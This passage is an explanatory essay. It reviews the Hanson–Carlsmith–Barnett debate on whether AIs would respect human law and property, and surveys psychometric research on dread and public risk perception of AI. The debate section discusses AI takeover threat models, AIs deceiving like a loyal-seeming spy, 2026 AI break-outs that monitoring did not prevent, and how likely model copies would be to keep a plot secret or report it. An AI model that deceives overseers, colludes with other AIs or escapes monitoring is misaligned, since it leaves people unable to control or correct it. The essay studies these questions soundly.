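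Hanson also expects steady progress, with many organisations supplying many AIs of similar ability and no single breakthrough that leaves everyone else behind. If an AI misbehaves, its maker and customers suffer most of the harm, so both have reason to watch it closely. The worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners. He would extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, where outsiders might suffer more than the organisation at fault.

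Hanson's last reason is that fear could keep even AIs with no affection for humans from attacking them and taking their property. Working adults could band together, kill the retired and take their property, but they don't, and Hanson doesn't think kindness is the main reason. People fear punishment and disapproval, and anyone planning such an attack should also fear making it easier for others to carry out the next one, in which they could be the victims.

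Carlsmith thinks this part of the case is under-argued. An AI that developers train to fit into the human economy could still have values unlike ours, just as a spy can be an excellent employee for years. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws and social incentives will keep protecting people once AIs hold most of the hard power, or the ability to use force.

Working adults have a reason to protect retired people's property because they expect to grow old themselves. No AI expects to become human, so it would have a similar reason to respect human property only if it believed that seizing it would make others, perhaps newer AIs, more likely to seize its own property later. That is possible, but it is a weaker reason than the one workers have. Hanson concedes some of this in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), where he hopes that faster, more capable successors would let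 older minds retire and live off their investments, but calls such hopes "far from assured" if culture changes fast enough.

Liability is also limited, because a court can take no more from a company than the company and its insurer own. A firm therefore faces the same penalty for a disaster that ruins it as for one a thousand times worse, and no court would exist after an extinction. A maker can also guard only against dangers it notices. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* disputes that owners would notice a dangerous growth in ability, arguing that developers have little idea what their models can do before, during or even for a while after training. The OpenAI break-outs of 2026 count against Hanson's view here, because monitoring did not prevent them and outsiders bore some of the harm.

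People could also lose control without any law being broken. Jan Kulveit (2025) and his co-authors argue that competition would wear away human influence even if no AI sought power. Hanson partly agrees. He thinks AIs may gradually grow richer than humans, who would live comfortably but no longer run civilisation. He considers this fair if AIs earned their position under the rules that now apply to people. Others find it unacceptable, but they disagree with him about values rather than risk.

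### Would human descendants be any better?

The other half of Hanson's comparison is about people. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he notes that human culture is highly changeable, as anthropologists have shown. He says culture has changed at about the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. People alive today might then share the world with more powerful humans who had very different values and so were "unaligned" in the sense that frightens people about AI.

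When Hanson put this to people who responded to him, most still worried far more about AIs, presuming that humans would share more of their values. He complains that they could say little about why. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a dialogue in which Katja Grace attempts an explanation. She suggests that although some values change, a core, such as wanting to be happy, hasn't changed much, and that biology keeps humans within bounds that need not apply to AI. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Still, every culture that anthropologists have studied consisted of people with human brains, so the variety of cultures shows how far human values can range, but not that AI values would stay within the same range.

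Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses the comparison to criticise the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year. As he paraphrases them, they argue that training an AI doesn't reveal what it will want once it is far more powerful, just as nobody could have foreseen from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception, and that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us. Hanson objects that the same reasoning implies that our human descendants, whom culture and selection will also change, would kill anyone weaker. Some people replied that AIs would change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He doubts that speed in clock time matters, and thinks culture makes humans very pliable. His objection succeeds only if he is right about human pliability, which returns the argument to Grace's point.

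Hanson also makes AIs seem less foreign by calling them our descendants. In Quillette, he says that most human "genes", broadly meaning whatever shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, now lie in culture and not in DNA. AIs that take on human humour, friendship, law and art would therefore carry our genes. He compares fear of them to a proposal that nobody should leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those at home. But nobody doubts that settlers in space would have human minds. The comparison helps only if AIs inherit what we value, which his opponents deny. Natural selection doesn't favour creatures that care for everything they help create, and even if it did, people would not be obliged to want what it favours.

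### Who may decide what the future values?

Hanson argues that human values will drift until the future holds nothing we would recognise as good. Carlsmith thinks that if this is right, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more control over it, not to relax about AI. Hanson replies by asking whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match their own. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. For example, beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that nobody had interfered with their values.

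He suggests that a better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after careful thought. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then Aristotle would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had prevented its abolition. But Hanson can't easily rely on this test, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. He seems to be left recommending a future that we would find horrifying even if we understood it fully.

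Carlsmith nevertheless concedes that Hanson has a point. He is uncomfortable with people today deciding what their successors will care about, and he thinks people who work on AI alignment should be too. He does reject Hanson's description of this as brainwashing or lobotomizing future people. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who lives by moral rules. That person has not tampered with Sally's mind. But training an AI today is not much like creating a mind from scratch, and Carlsmith admits that it raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

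Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, doubted that anyone could control the values of all future AIs and feared the concentration of power that trying would require. He still admitted that this approach, which he called "value totalitarianism", deserved to be among the options.

### Are AIs one group?

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, says that Carlsmith missed the part of Hanson's complaint about how prejudiced people often imagine that outsiders are all alike. Clever people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. Barnett expects the same of AIs. An AI that wanted to organise a violent takeover would have to tell other AIs, any of which might expose the plan, and an AI trained to catch deception would have no special reason to side with the deceiver.

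Suppose a plot needs 20 AIs and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 12 per cent. But if all 20 are copies of one model, they may all decide the same way, and the chance of secrecy could be as high as 90 per cent. Barnett objects to treating copies as a single agent, and the estimate depends heavily on whether he is right.

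Another commenter, Nick K., answered that Barnett was assuming a world with many reliably aligned AIs. Without them, humans could fare much the same even if AIs did not unite, because rival AI factions could fight over land and energy without caring who lived there. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* gives unity more weight. An AI force that was united, powerful and wholly indifferent to people would plausibly try to take control, but if it lacked either unity or total indifference, the outcome would be hard to predict. Many social scientists think war usually leaves both sides worse off than compromise, which would give divided AIs a reason to bargain as long as humans still had something to offer.

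### What evidence would decide it?

Hanson's premise compares AIs with humans, so a list of AI misdeeds can't refute it, because human employees also steal, lie and break into computers. A fair test would give AI agents and human staff similar work, access and chances to escape notice, then compare how often each broke the rules and how much harm they did. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation of GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour is that its training carried over well to new situations. He grants that the model might understand human morality without caring about it. Good behaviour under supervision fits both explanations, so it is more useful to study how an AI behaves when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

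Researchers could also check whether developers can predict what training will produce. In the comments on Hanson's 2025 post, Falk Lieder argues that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things and new foods can trigger them. If AI training goes wrong in equally regular ways, developers could forecast the failures and prevent some of them. Erich Grunewald doubts this because the same method would hardly have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. Developers could provide evidence either way by writing down their forecasts before training a model.

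Barnett's claim about unity can be tested on a small scale by giving an AI the chance to report a copy of itself, or a different company's model, and seeing whether it does. Hanson's expectation of many evenly matched suppliers depends on the pace of progress, on which the evidence is mixed. He points to centuries of fairly steady growth, while Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. A similar jump in general ability could leave one developer's AI with no rival strong enough to deter it.

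Nobody can test the argument about law in the way that matters most, by letting AIs hold most of the hard power and seeing whether they still respect people's rights. In 2019 Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more later. But people might learn whether powerful AIs would respect their rights only when they could no longer act on the answer.

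## How does dread affect people's judgement of new technologies?

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published a study in which members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. The study began the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers find the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. One of those dimensions is dread, the feeling that a hazard is catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and beyond one's control. A superintelligence that had escaped human control could easily have all four qualities, so if dread makes people overestimate the dangers of technology, AI is an obvious place to look for the effect.

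### How psychologists measure dread

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. Thirty-three participants rated the 30 items by the risk of dying from them, and the other 42 rated them by their benefits to society. Each participant gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others relative to it, so an item with a risk score of 20 seemed twice as risky as the safest one.

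Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to be. According to the instructions, an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as restrictive laws, so the answers roughly measure how much regulation people wanted. Finally, they rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. They judged whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well it is known to the people exposed and to science, and whether personal skill can prevent harm. They also judged whether the risk is new, whether it kills many people together, whether people feel a gut-level dread of it, and whether a mishap would be fatal.

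Averaging these ratings gives nine numbers for each hazard, and many of them rise and fall together. For example, people tend to dread hazards that seem to kill many people at once, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that would explain such overlaps, much as overall size explains why tall people tend to have big feet. Two dimensions accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the nine ratings. The first was dread, and the second, which researchers call "unknown", combined delayed harm, newness and poor understanding.

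Each hazard then has a score for dread and a score for how unknown it is, and researchers can check whether these scores predict how risky the hazard seems to people. In the 2013 data, the two scores accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Hazards with more dread seemed riskier, but hazards that were more unknown seemed less risky, which counts against the idea that unfamiliarity is enough to frighten people. However, the 30 hazards came from the 1970s, and the best-understood ones include smoking and handguns, so a list of newer technologies might give a different result.

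The link between perceived risk and the wish for regulation also proved less stable than it had seemed. Slovic's influential review *Perception of risk* (1987) reported that people want stricter regulation of hazards they dread more. In the 1978 study, the correlation between how risky an item seemed and how much safer people wanted it to be was 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other. By 2013 these figures had fallen to 0.25 and 0.19, too low to rule out chance. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet on average people found their present risk acceptable. Motor vehicles scored only 50, but the participants who had judged risk wanted them to be nearly eight times safer. Evidently, people who fear a technology do not always want more control over it, at least when they have political or practical reasons to accept the danger.

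### The case of nuclear power

Nuclear power is the standard example of a technology that people dread more than its death toll would justify. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and his colleagues compared how risky various hazards seemed to members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business and community service club, and a small group of professional risk assessors. They also collected the best available estimates of how many Americans each hazard killed in a year.

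| Hazard | Rank among League members (1 = riskiest of 30) | Rank among experts | Estimated US deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Smoking | 4 | 2 | 150,000 |
| Swimming | 19 | 10 | 3,000 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 | 2,300 |

The experts' ratings followed the death estimates so closely that the researchers concluded the experts treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Students also ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, but the club members ranked it eighth, so the fear was not universal even among lay people.

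Lay people knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they were thinking of a disastrous one. When researchers asked how many more people would die if the next year were disastrous, almost 40 per cent of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter gave answers implying at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the next year were about two million to one, assuming 100 reactors.

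Events since then have been much closer to the experts' view. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and the World Health Organization has estimated that up to 4,000 of those most exposed may eventually die of it. Per unit of electricity, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution. But the experts had been overconfident. In January 1979 the American nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the Reactor Safety Study's summary, because reviewers had found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down two months later. People had some reason to distrust the two-million-to-one figure, even if they were wrong about the 100,000 deaths.

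Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, notes that the public sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as very risky but is fairly relaxed about medical X-rays and radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. Most radiation experts are less worried than the public about nuclear power and more worried about X-rays and radon. If dread biases people's judgement of radiation, it seems to leave them too calm about some sources as well as too frightened of others.

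Fear of nuclear power has also outlasted its novelty. In 1978, nuclear power stood far apart from the other hazards on both dimensions. By 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants ranked it only tenth on "unknown", but still gave it the second-highest risk score, 64. *"How Our Brains Work" in Perceptions of Nuclear Power* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) notes that many people still fear it. People could likewise get used to AI and still dread it.

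### Judging by feeling

The correlations cannot show that dread distorts judgement, since people might dread nuclear power because they have already concluded that it is dangerous. To find out whether feelings change beliefs about risk, researchers have to change the feelings and then measure the beliefs.

Slovic and others proposed that people use an affect heuristic, in which they judge how risky or useful a thing is by how good or bad it feels. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a sense of goodness or badness that arises quickly and automatically, as when a person reads the word "treasure". If people rely on this feeling to judge technologies, they should see the ones they dislike as more dangerous and less useful than the ones they like. In reality, risk and benefit need not be opposites. People keep using many dangerous things, such as surgery,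 because they are so useful.

Some of the same researchers tested this in two experiments, published in 2000. In one, people judged risks and benefits under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and their tendency to see risk and benefit as opposites grew stronger. In the other, people read about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. For example, some read that nuclear power had large benefits, and others read that its risks were low. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risks, and those who read that the risks were low tended to raise their estimate of the benefits, although neither group had learned anything new about the quality they re-estimated.

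This is the best evidence that feelings can change what people believe about a technology's dangers. It is not conclusive, because a person might reasonably assume that engineers and regulators take more care over an important technology, but time pressure shouldn't strengthen that reasoning. The heuristic can also work in either direction. Someone who loves using a chatbot may underestimate the risks of AI for the same reason that someone who finds it creepy may exaggerate them.

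In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, one group judged the risks of 30 items and another judged the benefits, so no participant's feeling about an item could influence both scores. Their finding of practically no correlation between risks and benefits therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the theory.

### When the odds stop mattering

A strong feeling can also make people insensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) offered people a choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 70 per cent chose the money. When either prize had only a 1 per cent chance, 65 per cent chose the kiss. Apparently, an emotional prize loses much less of its appeal than money does when it becomes unlikely.

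In one study, people would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, they would pay $7 if its chance was 1 per cent and $10 if it was 99 per cent. They would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome would be while largely ignoring how likely it is.

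Other evidence is mixed. People waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether the chance of a shock was 50 or 100 per cent, which suggests that physical arousal, at least, depends little on the odds. But when people in another experiment chose between gambles involving electric shocks, they weighted the probabilities about as people usually do in gambles over money. Probability neglect therefore seems to depend on how researchers ask the question, and people may find it unusually hard to answer by putting a price on a shock.

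Human extinction provokes strong emotion, so probability neglect is a serious possibility in debates about AI. People showing it would demand the same precautions however small the chance of extinction became. Researchers could test for this by giving groups different odds of extinction and asking each group how much economic growth it would give up to remove the risk.

Acting on dread can lead to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the following 12 months with the pattern of earlier years and estimated that about 1,500 more people had died because of the switch, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. The road safety researchers Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated that terrorists would have had to cause a disaster on the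 scale of 11 September about once a month for flying to become as dangerous as driving.

Gigerenzer's figure depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway, which nobody can observe. Some travellers probably drove to avoid the new queues at airports rather than out of fear, and nobody knew in September 2001 that there would be no more hijackings. Still, hijackings were very unlikely to happen once a month, the rate at which flying would have been as dangerous as driving. People who drove long distances out of dread were responding to a real threat, but mostly in a way that made them less safe.

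### Where people place AI

Researchers often assume that AI is a dreaded technology, though the measurements are less clear-cut. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), for example, describes AI as a typical case of a hazard that is new and seems hard to control, two qualities that tend to go with high perceived risk.

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI was the only hazard that rated high on both dread and being unknown. Yet the workers rated it and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven, well below malware and the theft of passwords or identities. For every hazard, workers who felt more dread saw more risk, but how unknown the hazard seemed to them had little or no connection with how risky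 they thought it was.

The workers found AI strange but mostly did not find it very threatening, which is a problem for the idea that people find AI threatening because it is strange. However, the questionnaire described generative AI as software, such as ChatGPT, that makes text, images and video, and it had no questions about superintelligence. The study also compared AI with crimes like identity theft, which are harmful by definition, while AI has many harmless uses.

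In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) compiled a much larger set of ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky these sources were, and another of 2,360 rated them on the usual nine qualities. A single dimension, made up largely of qualities such as dread and deadliness, accounted for most of the variation in perceived risk, with a correlation of 0.82. The "unknown" dimension did not separate cleanly from it. The usual division into two dimensions may partly be a product of the short lists of hazards that earlier researchers used.

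The nine qualities together predicted about 82 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. When Hussain and colleagues added information about which words people associate with each hazard, the figure rose to 91 per cent, so the standard questions don't capture everything relevant, including part of the emotion that a word evokes. The ratings date from October 2022 at the latest, just before the release of ChatGPT. They are now most useful as a baseline for measuring how perceptions of AI have changed.

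*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) examined how people combine the risks and benefits of AI into an overall opinion. It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person judged 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs or treating humans as a threat. With answers rescaled to run from −100 to +100, the public averaged 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, while the experts averaged 19 for risk and 15 for benefit.

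Benefits counted roughly twice as much as risks in the public's overall opinion of AI, and three times as much in the experts'. If a member of the public saw AI as 20 points riskier, with the benefits unchanged, their overall opinion would typically be about 7 points lower, and an expert's would be about 4 points lower. Twenty extra points of benefit would raise the public's opinion by about 14 points and the experts' by about 12. One would not expect benefits to count for more than risks if dread dominated people's thinking about AI.

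People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts. The correlation was −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among the experts. Perhaps the experts relied less on a general feeling about AI and more on what they knew about each application. But the correlation could also arise without any heuristic, for example if some people had read mostly about AI's failures and others mostly about its successes.

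Compared with the experts, the public also thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control. Brauner and colleagues' figures can't show which group was closer to the truth. The experts knew more about the technology, but many also work on it, and the researchers recruited them partly through their own contacts. Neither group is wrong to weigh risk differently, since people can reasonably disagree about how much danger a benefit is worth.

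### Control is not the same as dread

Researchers often treat a feeling of having no control as part of dread, which matters here because much of the argument about AI is about control. But in the 1978 study, controllability belonged mainly to the other dimension, along with newness and lack of knowledge. In the 2013 replication, it was part of dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined how Americans saw Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate dimension. For all four, catastrophe, gut-level dread and deadliness went together, as did being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists.

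Someone who is terrified of AI might therefore get the same dread score as someone who calmly judges that nobody could correct it if it went wrong, although only the first is an obvious candidate for a bias caused by fear.

The standard question about control, whether you could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence", is also a poor match for loss of control in the AI debate. An airline passenger would have to answer no, even though the pilots have control of the plane. Loss of control over AI would be more like the pilots being unable to steer. Someone who says they have no personal control over AI may only mean that they don't work at an AI company.

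### Does dread track values or errors?

Slovic and Sunstein disagree about how to interpret the gap between lay and expert judgements of risk. Slovic thinks lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts. Lay people care about whether those exposed to a risk agreed to it, whether they also get the benefits, and whether a disaster could wipe out a community or harm future generations. A count of annual deaths leaves all of this out. On this view, dread is a rough but useful signal that something people value is at stake.

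He also argues that counting deaths requires value judgements of its own. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per miner. Both figures are correct, but a mining company might prefer the first and a miners' union the second, and statistics can't determine which one measures the "real" risk.

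Sunstein accepts that some deaths are worse than others, for instance because they involve more suffering. But he thinks much of the gap comes from mistakes. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, neglect the probability of harm and overlook the risks of the alternative. He also doubts that the psychometric studies reveal people's considered values, because the researchers chose the nine qualities and the participants only filled in the scales. A high correlation between dread and perceived risk does not show that people would, on reflection, give dread as a reason for treating a hazard as riskier.

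Sunstein thinks even "involuntary" is less clear than it looks. People choose to fly, and many people who breathe polluted air could in principle move away. These groups differ in how much they know about the danger and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. He thinks governments should base regulation on a careful comparison of costs and benefits, taking account of the public's values but not its factual errors. Slovic would give the public a larger part in deciding what counts as a risk.

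An experiment on nuclear power shows how hard it can be to separate values from errors. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports that people supported it more when they saw only numbers for its risks and did not know which technology the numbers described. Sunstein could say that the name triggers a fear the facts do not justify. Slovic could answer that the name adds information about radioactive waste and nuclear weapons that the numbers may have left out. A better test would give everyone that information and check whether the name still made a difference.

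Sunstein's account works best where people are only trying to stay alive. Someone who drove across the country in late 2001 instead of flying, to be safe, chose badly by their own standard, and so does someone who ignores radon at home because it is natural. Slovic's account works better for decisions made on behalf of others, such as where to bury nuclear waste. Both accounts apply to advanced AI. A few companies are taking a risk on behalf of everyone else, most of whom never agreed to it, and people can object to that whatever the odds. But their objection is no reason to think a catastrophe is more likely. If dread raises their estimate of the probability, Slovic's defence does not justify the increase.

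### How often were past alarms false?

People who are relaxed about AI often point out that earlier generations panicked over technologies that turned out to be harmless. In the 1890s, for example, some doctors warned that cycling would give women a permanently strained "bicycle face". If most fears of technology have been wrong, that would be a reason to discount fears of AI.

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. Only four were clear cases in which a government had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist or to be very small. These were the swine flu that American officials expected in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American corn. In many of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In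 some, no government had acted on the alarm.

The review undermines the claim that fears about technology are usually wrong, because most of the critics' own examples fail to support it. But it does not show that only 5 per cent of alarms are false, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that people were already arguing about and counted an alarm as false only if it had led to regulation, so bicycle face would not qualify. They are also sympathetic to precaution, and a sceptic might have classified some unsettled cases differently.

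False alarms can do harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and some developed a rare paralysing illness linked to the vaccine. Ignoring a true alarm can do far more harm. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not completely ban asbestos until 1999.

Public fear often fades when evidence shows that a technology is safe. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* cites artificial sweeteners, silicone breast implants and the fields around power lines. But fear can also fade just because people get used to a danger. When a few German cows caught mad cow disease in 2000, 85 per cent of Germans in a poll called it a serious threat to public health. In Britain, where people had lived with the disease for 14 years and more than 100 had died of it, only 40 per cent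 did.

The record of past alarms is least useful for judging the most extreme fears about AI, because if a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. The record is more useful for judging less extreme fears, such as AI agents breaking into computer systems, but such incidents have now happened and are a better guide than past alarms.

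## What makes people feel threatened by an AI?

Ratings of dread show how frightening AI seems compared with other hazards, but not which features of an AI frighten people. Researchers can test this by describing the same machine differently to different people and comparing their reactions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 2,702 American adults. The descriptions varied the AI's autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). Stories about AI usually combine the two, which makes it hard to tell which one bothers people.

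### The assistant that turned itself on

Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and finds and summarises information. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time. It did so when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. The version without autonomy stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the one without sentience felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

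Pauketat and colleagues measured perceived harm by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with three statements, such as that AIs may harm future generations. Another three statements measured support for bans, for example on developing "AI-enhanced humans". All six were about AI in general, not Corion.

The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Pauketat and colleagues reported the last two experiments in another unit, so those figures are rough equivalents.

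| Experiment | People | What varied | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Autonomy raised it (0.28) | None detected |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Sentience raised it (0.32) | Sentience raised it (0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Autonomy raised it (0.24); none detected for sentience | Sentience lowered it (0.15); none detected for autonomy |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both, without the words "autonomy" and "sentience" | Autonomy raised it (0.11); none detected for sentience | None detected |

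Autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful in every experiment. In the first, the difference was about half a point on the seven-point scale. A randomly chosen person who had read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if autonomy had no effect. In the largest experiment, the figure was about 53 per cent.

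Sentience made AI seem more harmful only in the second experiment, where the description did not mention autonomy. Participants seem to have inferred autonomy from sentience, since those who read that Corion had feelings rated it about 37 points more autonomous, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who read that it had none. When the later experiments also described Corion's autonomy, its feelings no longer made a detectable difference to perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues think sentience had seemed threatening because it suggested autonomy, and an exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment gave this some support. They also note that ChatGPT came out before the third experiment, so the news about AI had changed.

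Sentience had a larger average effect on people's reactions than autonomy did (0.90 against 0.70). But those averages cover all the questions, including how much of a mind Corion seemed to have, and sentience unsurprisingly affected those answers strongly.

Pauketat and colleagues' first experiment gives some evidence against Robin Hanson's view that fear of AI is a form of othering. Reading about an autonomous AI made people see AIs as more harmful, but also agree more that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. If fear of AI worked like prejudice against outsiders, we would expect a more threatening AI to lose moral standing. However, the story about the unfair boss may have encouraged sympathy for Corion when it seemed to have a will of its own.

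### Is it a bias to fear autonomy?

Unlike glowing red eyes, autonomy has some bearing on how dangerous an AI is. An assistant that turns itself on and changes its own goals is a small step towards loss of control. Reading about the wind is harmless, but a machine that can abandon its work to do so might also abandon it for something harmful.

An AI's feelings, such as enjoyment of a breeze, have much less to do with how dangerous it is than its autonomy does. If participants had rated an AI with feelings as more harmful even when they knew how autonomous it was, that would have looked more like a bias. The third and fourth experiments found no sign of this, so on the whole participants responded to autonomy, the more relevant feature.

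Bias is still possible, because participants were judging AI in general. Participants who believed Corion was a real new product had learned something about how far the technology had come and could reasonably become more worried, but those who knew it was made up had no reason to change their opinion of real AI. The experiments can't distinguish reasonable increases in worry from biased ones.

Comparing the two versions of Corion also doesn't test whether people fear powerful minds, because both versions did the same office work. To test Edward Clint's theory about formidable strangers, an experimenter would have to vary how much the assistant can do while keeping its autonomy the same.

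Reading about an autonomous AI also did not detectably increase support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI tended to favour bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. This is only weak evidence against the claim that fear makes people demand too much control. Given those correlations, one would expect the small increases in perceived harm to raise support for bans by about half as much, and the experiments could easily have missed an effect of that size. The proposed bans also matched the fear poorly, since a person alarmed by a self-directed office assistant has no particular reason to outlaw AI-enhanced humans. Earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues cite did find that describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research.

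### Eerie machines

People may find a machine creepy without thinking it is dangerous. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that robots become more appealing as they look more human, until they look almost human and suddenly repel people. He called this dip the uncanny valley. In 2017 Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler suggested that machines can also disturb people by thinking or feeling too much like a person, an effect they called the "uncanny valley of mind".

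In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) tested whether people feel more uneasy about a robot if it is described as having a mind. Some participants read that a fictional robot, Ellix, could think and feel, and others read that it was a simple tool that followed instructions. They then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 to 7. Among 391 German speakers, ratings averaged 3.4 for the robot with a mind and 1.9 for the tool. Among 617 Americans, they averaged 3.8 and 2.4. The effect sizes were 0.98 and 0.74, several times larger than the effects of autonomy on perceived harm in Pauketat and colleagues' experiments.

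The comparison is rough, because people rated their feelings about Ellix itself, and Ellix gained agency and emotions together. Still, it suggests that making people uneasy about a machine's mind is much easier than making them believe AI is harmful. Even the robot with a mind scored below the middle of the scale, so the typical reaction was closer to mild discomfort than to terror.

Grundke and colleagues also looked at who felt the most discomfort. Among German speakers with a strongly negative attitude to robots, the robot with a mind scored about two points higher than the tool, compared with one point among those with a mild attitude. Interest in technology had the opposite effect, reducing the gap from about two points to one. The American results were similar. The strength of the reaction therefore depends a lot on the person. It could still come from an evolved fear, since people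 also vary in their fear of spiders, and even technology enthusiasts found the robot with a mind somewhat eerier.

People who readily see human qualities in things like cars did not react reliably differently from others. This is mildly surprising if people fear machines because they anthropomorphise them, but participants were told outright that Ellix could think and feel, which left little for them to imagine.

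### Do people fear aliens and gods?

If people have a general fear of powerful, unfamiliar minds, it should show in their reactions to minds other than AI. Clint relied on stories of hostile aliens. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues examined what people wrote when they imagined or read about such a discovery. They used software to calculate the percentage of words that expressed positive or negative emotion, or concerned reward or risk.

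In one study, about 500 Americans imagined that scientists had just found microbes beyond Earth. Positive words made up 5.1 per cent of their descriptions of how they would react, and negative words 1.3 per cent. In another, 256 people read a real 1996 newspaper article about possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite. Their responses were 4.7 per cent positive words and 0.5 per cent negative. Words about reward were also more common than words about risk in both studies.

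Kwon and colleagues report one exception, in which people saw more risk than reward. They base this on average ratings of 4.0 for how concerned people would be about risks and 2.5 for how excited they would be about rewards. But they describe the scale as running from 1 for strong agreement to 7 for strong disagreement. On that scale, the averages would mean that people were more excited than concerned, consistent with the rest of the results.

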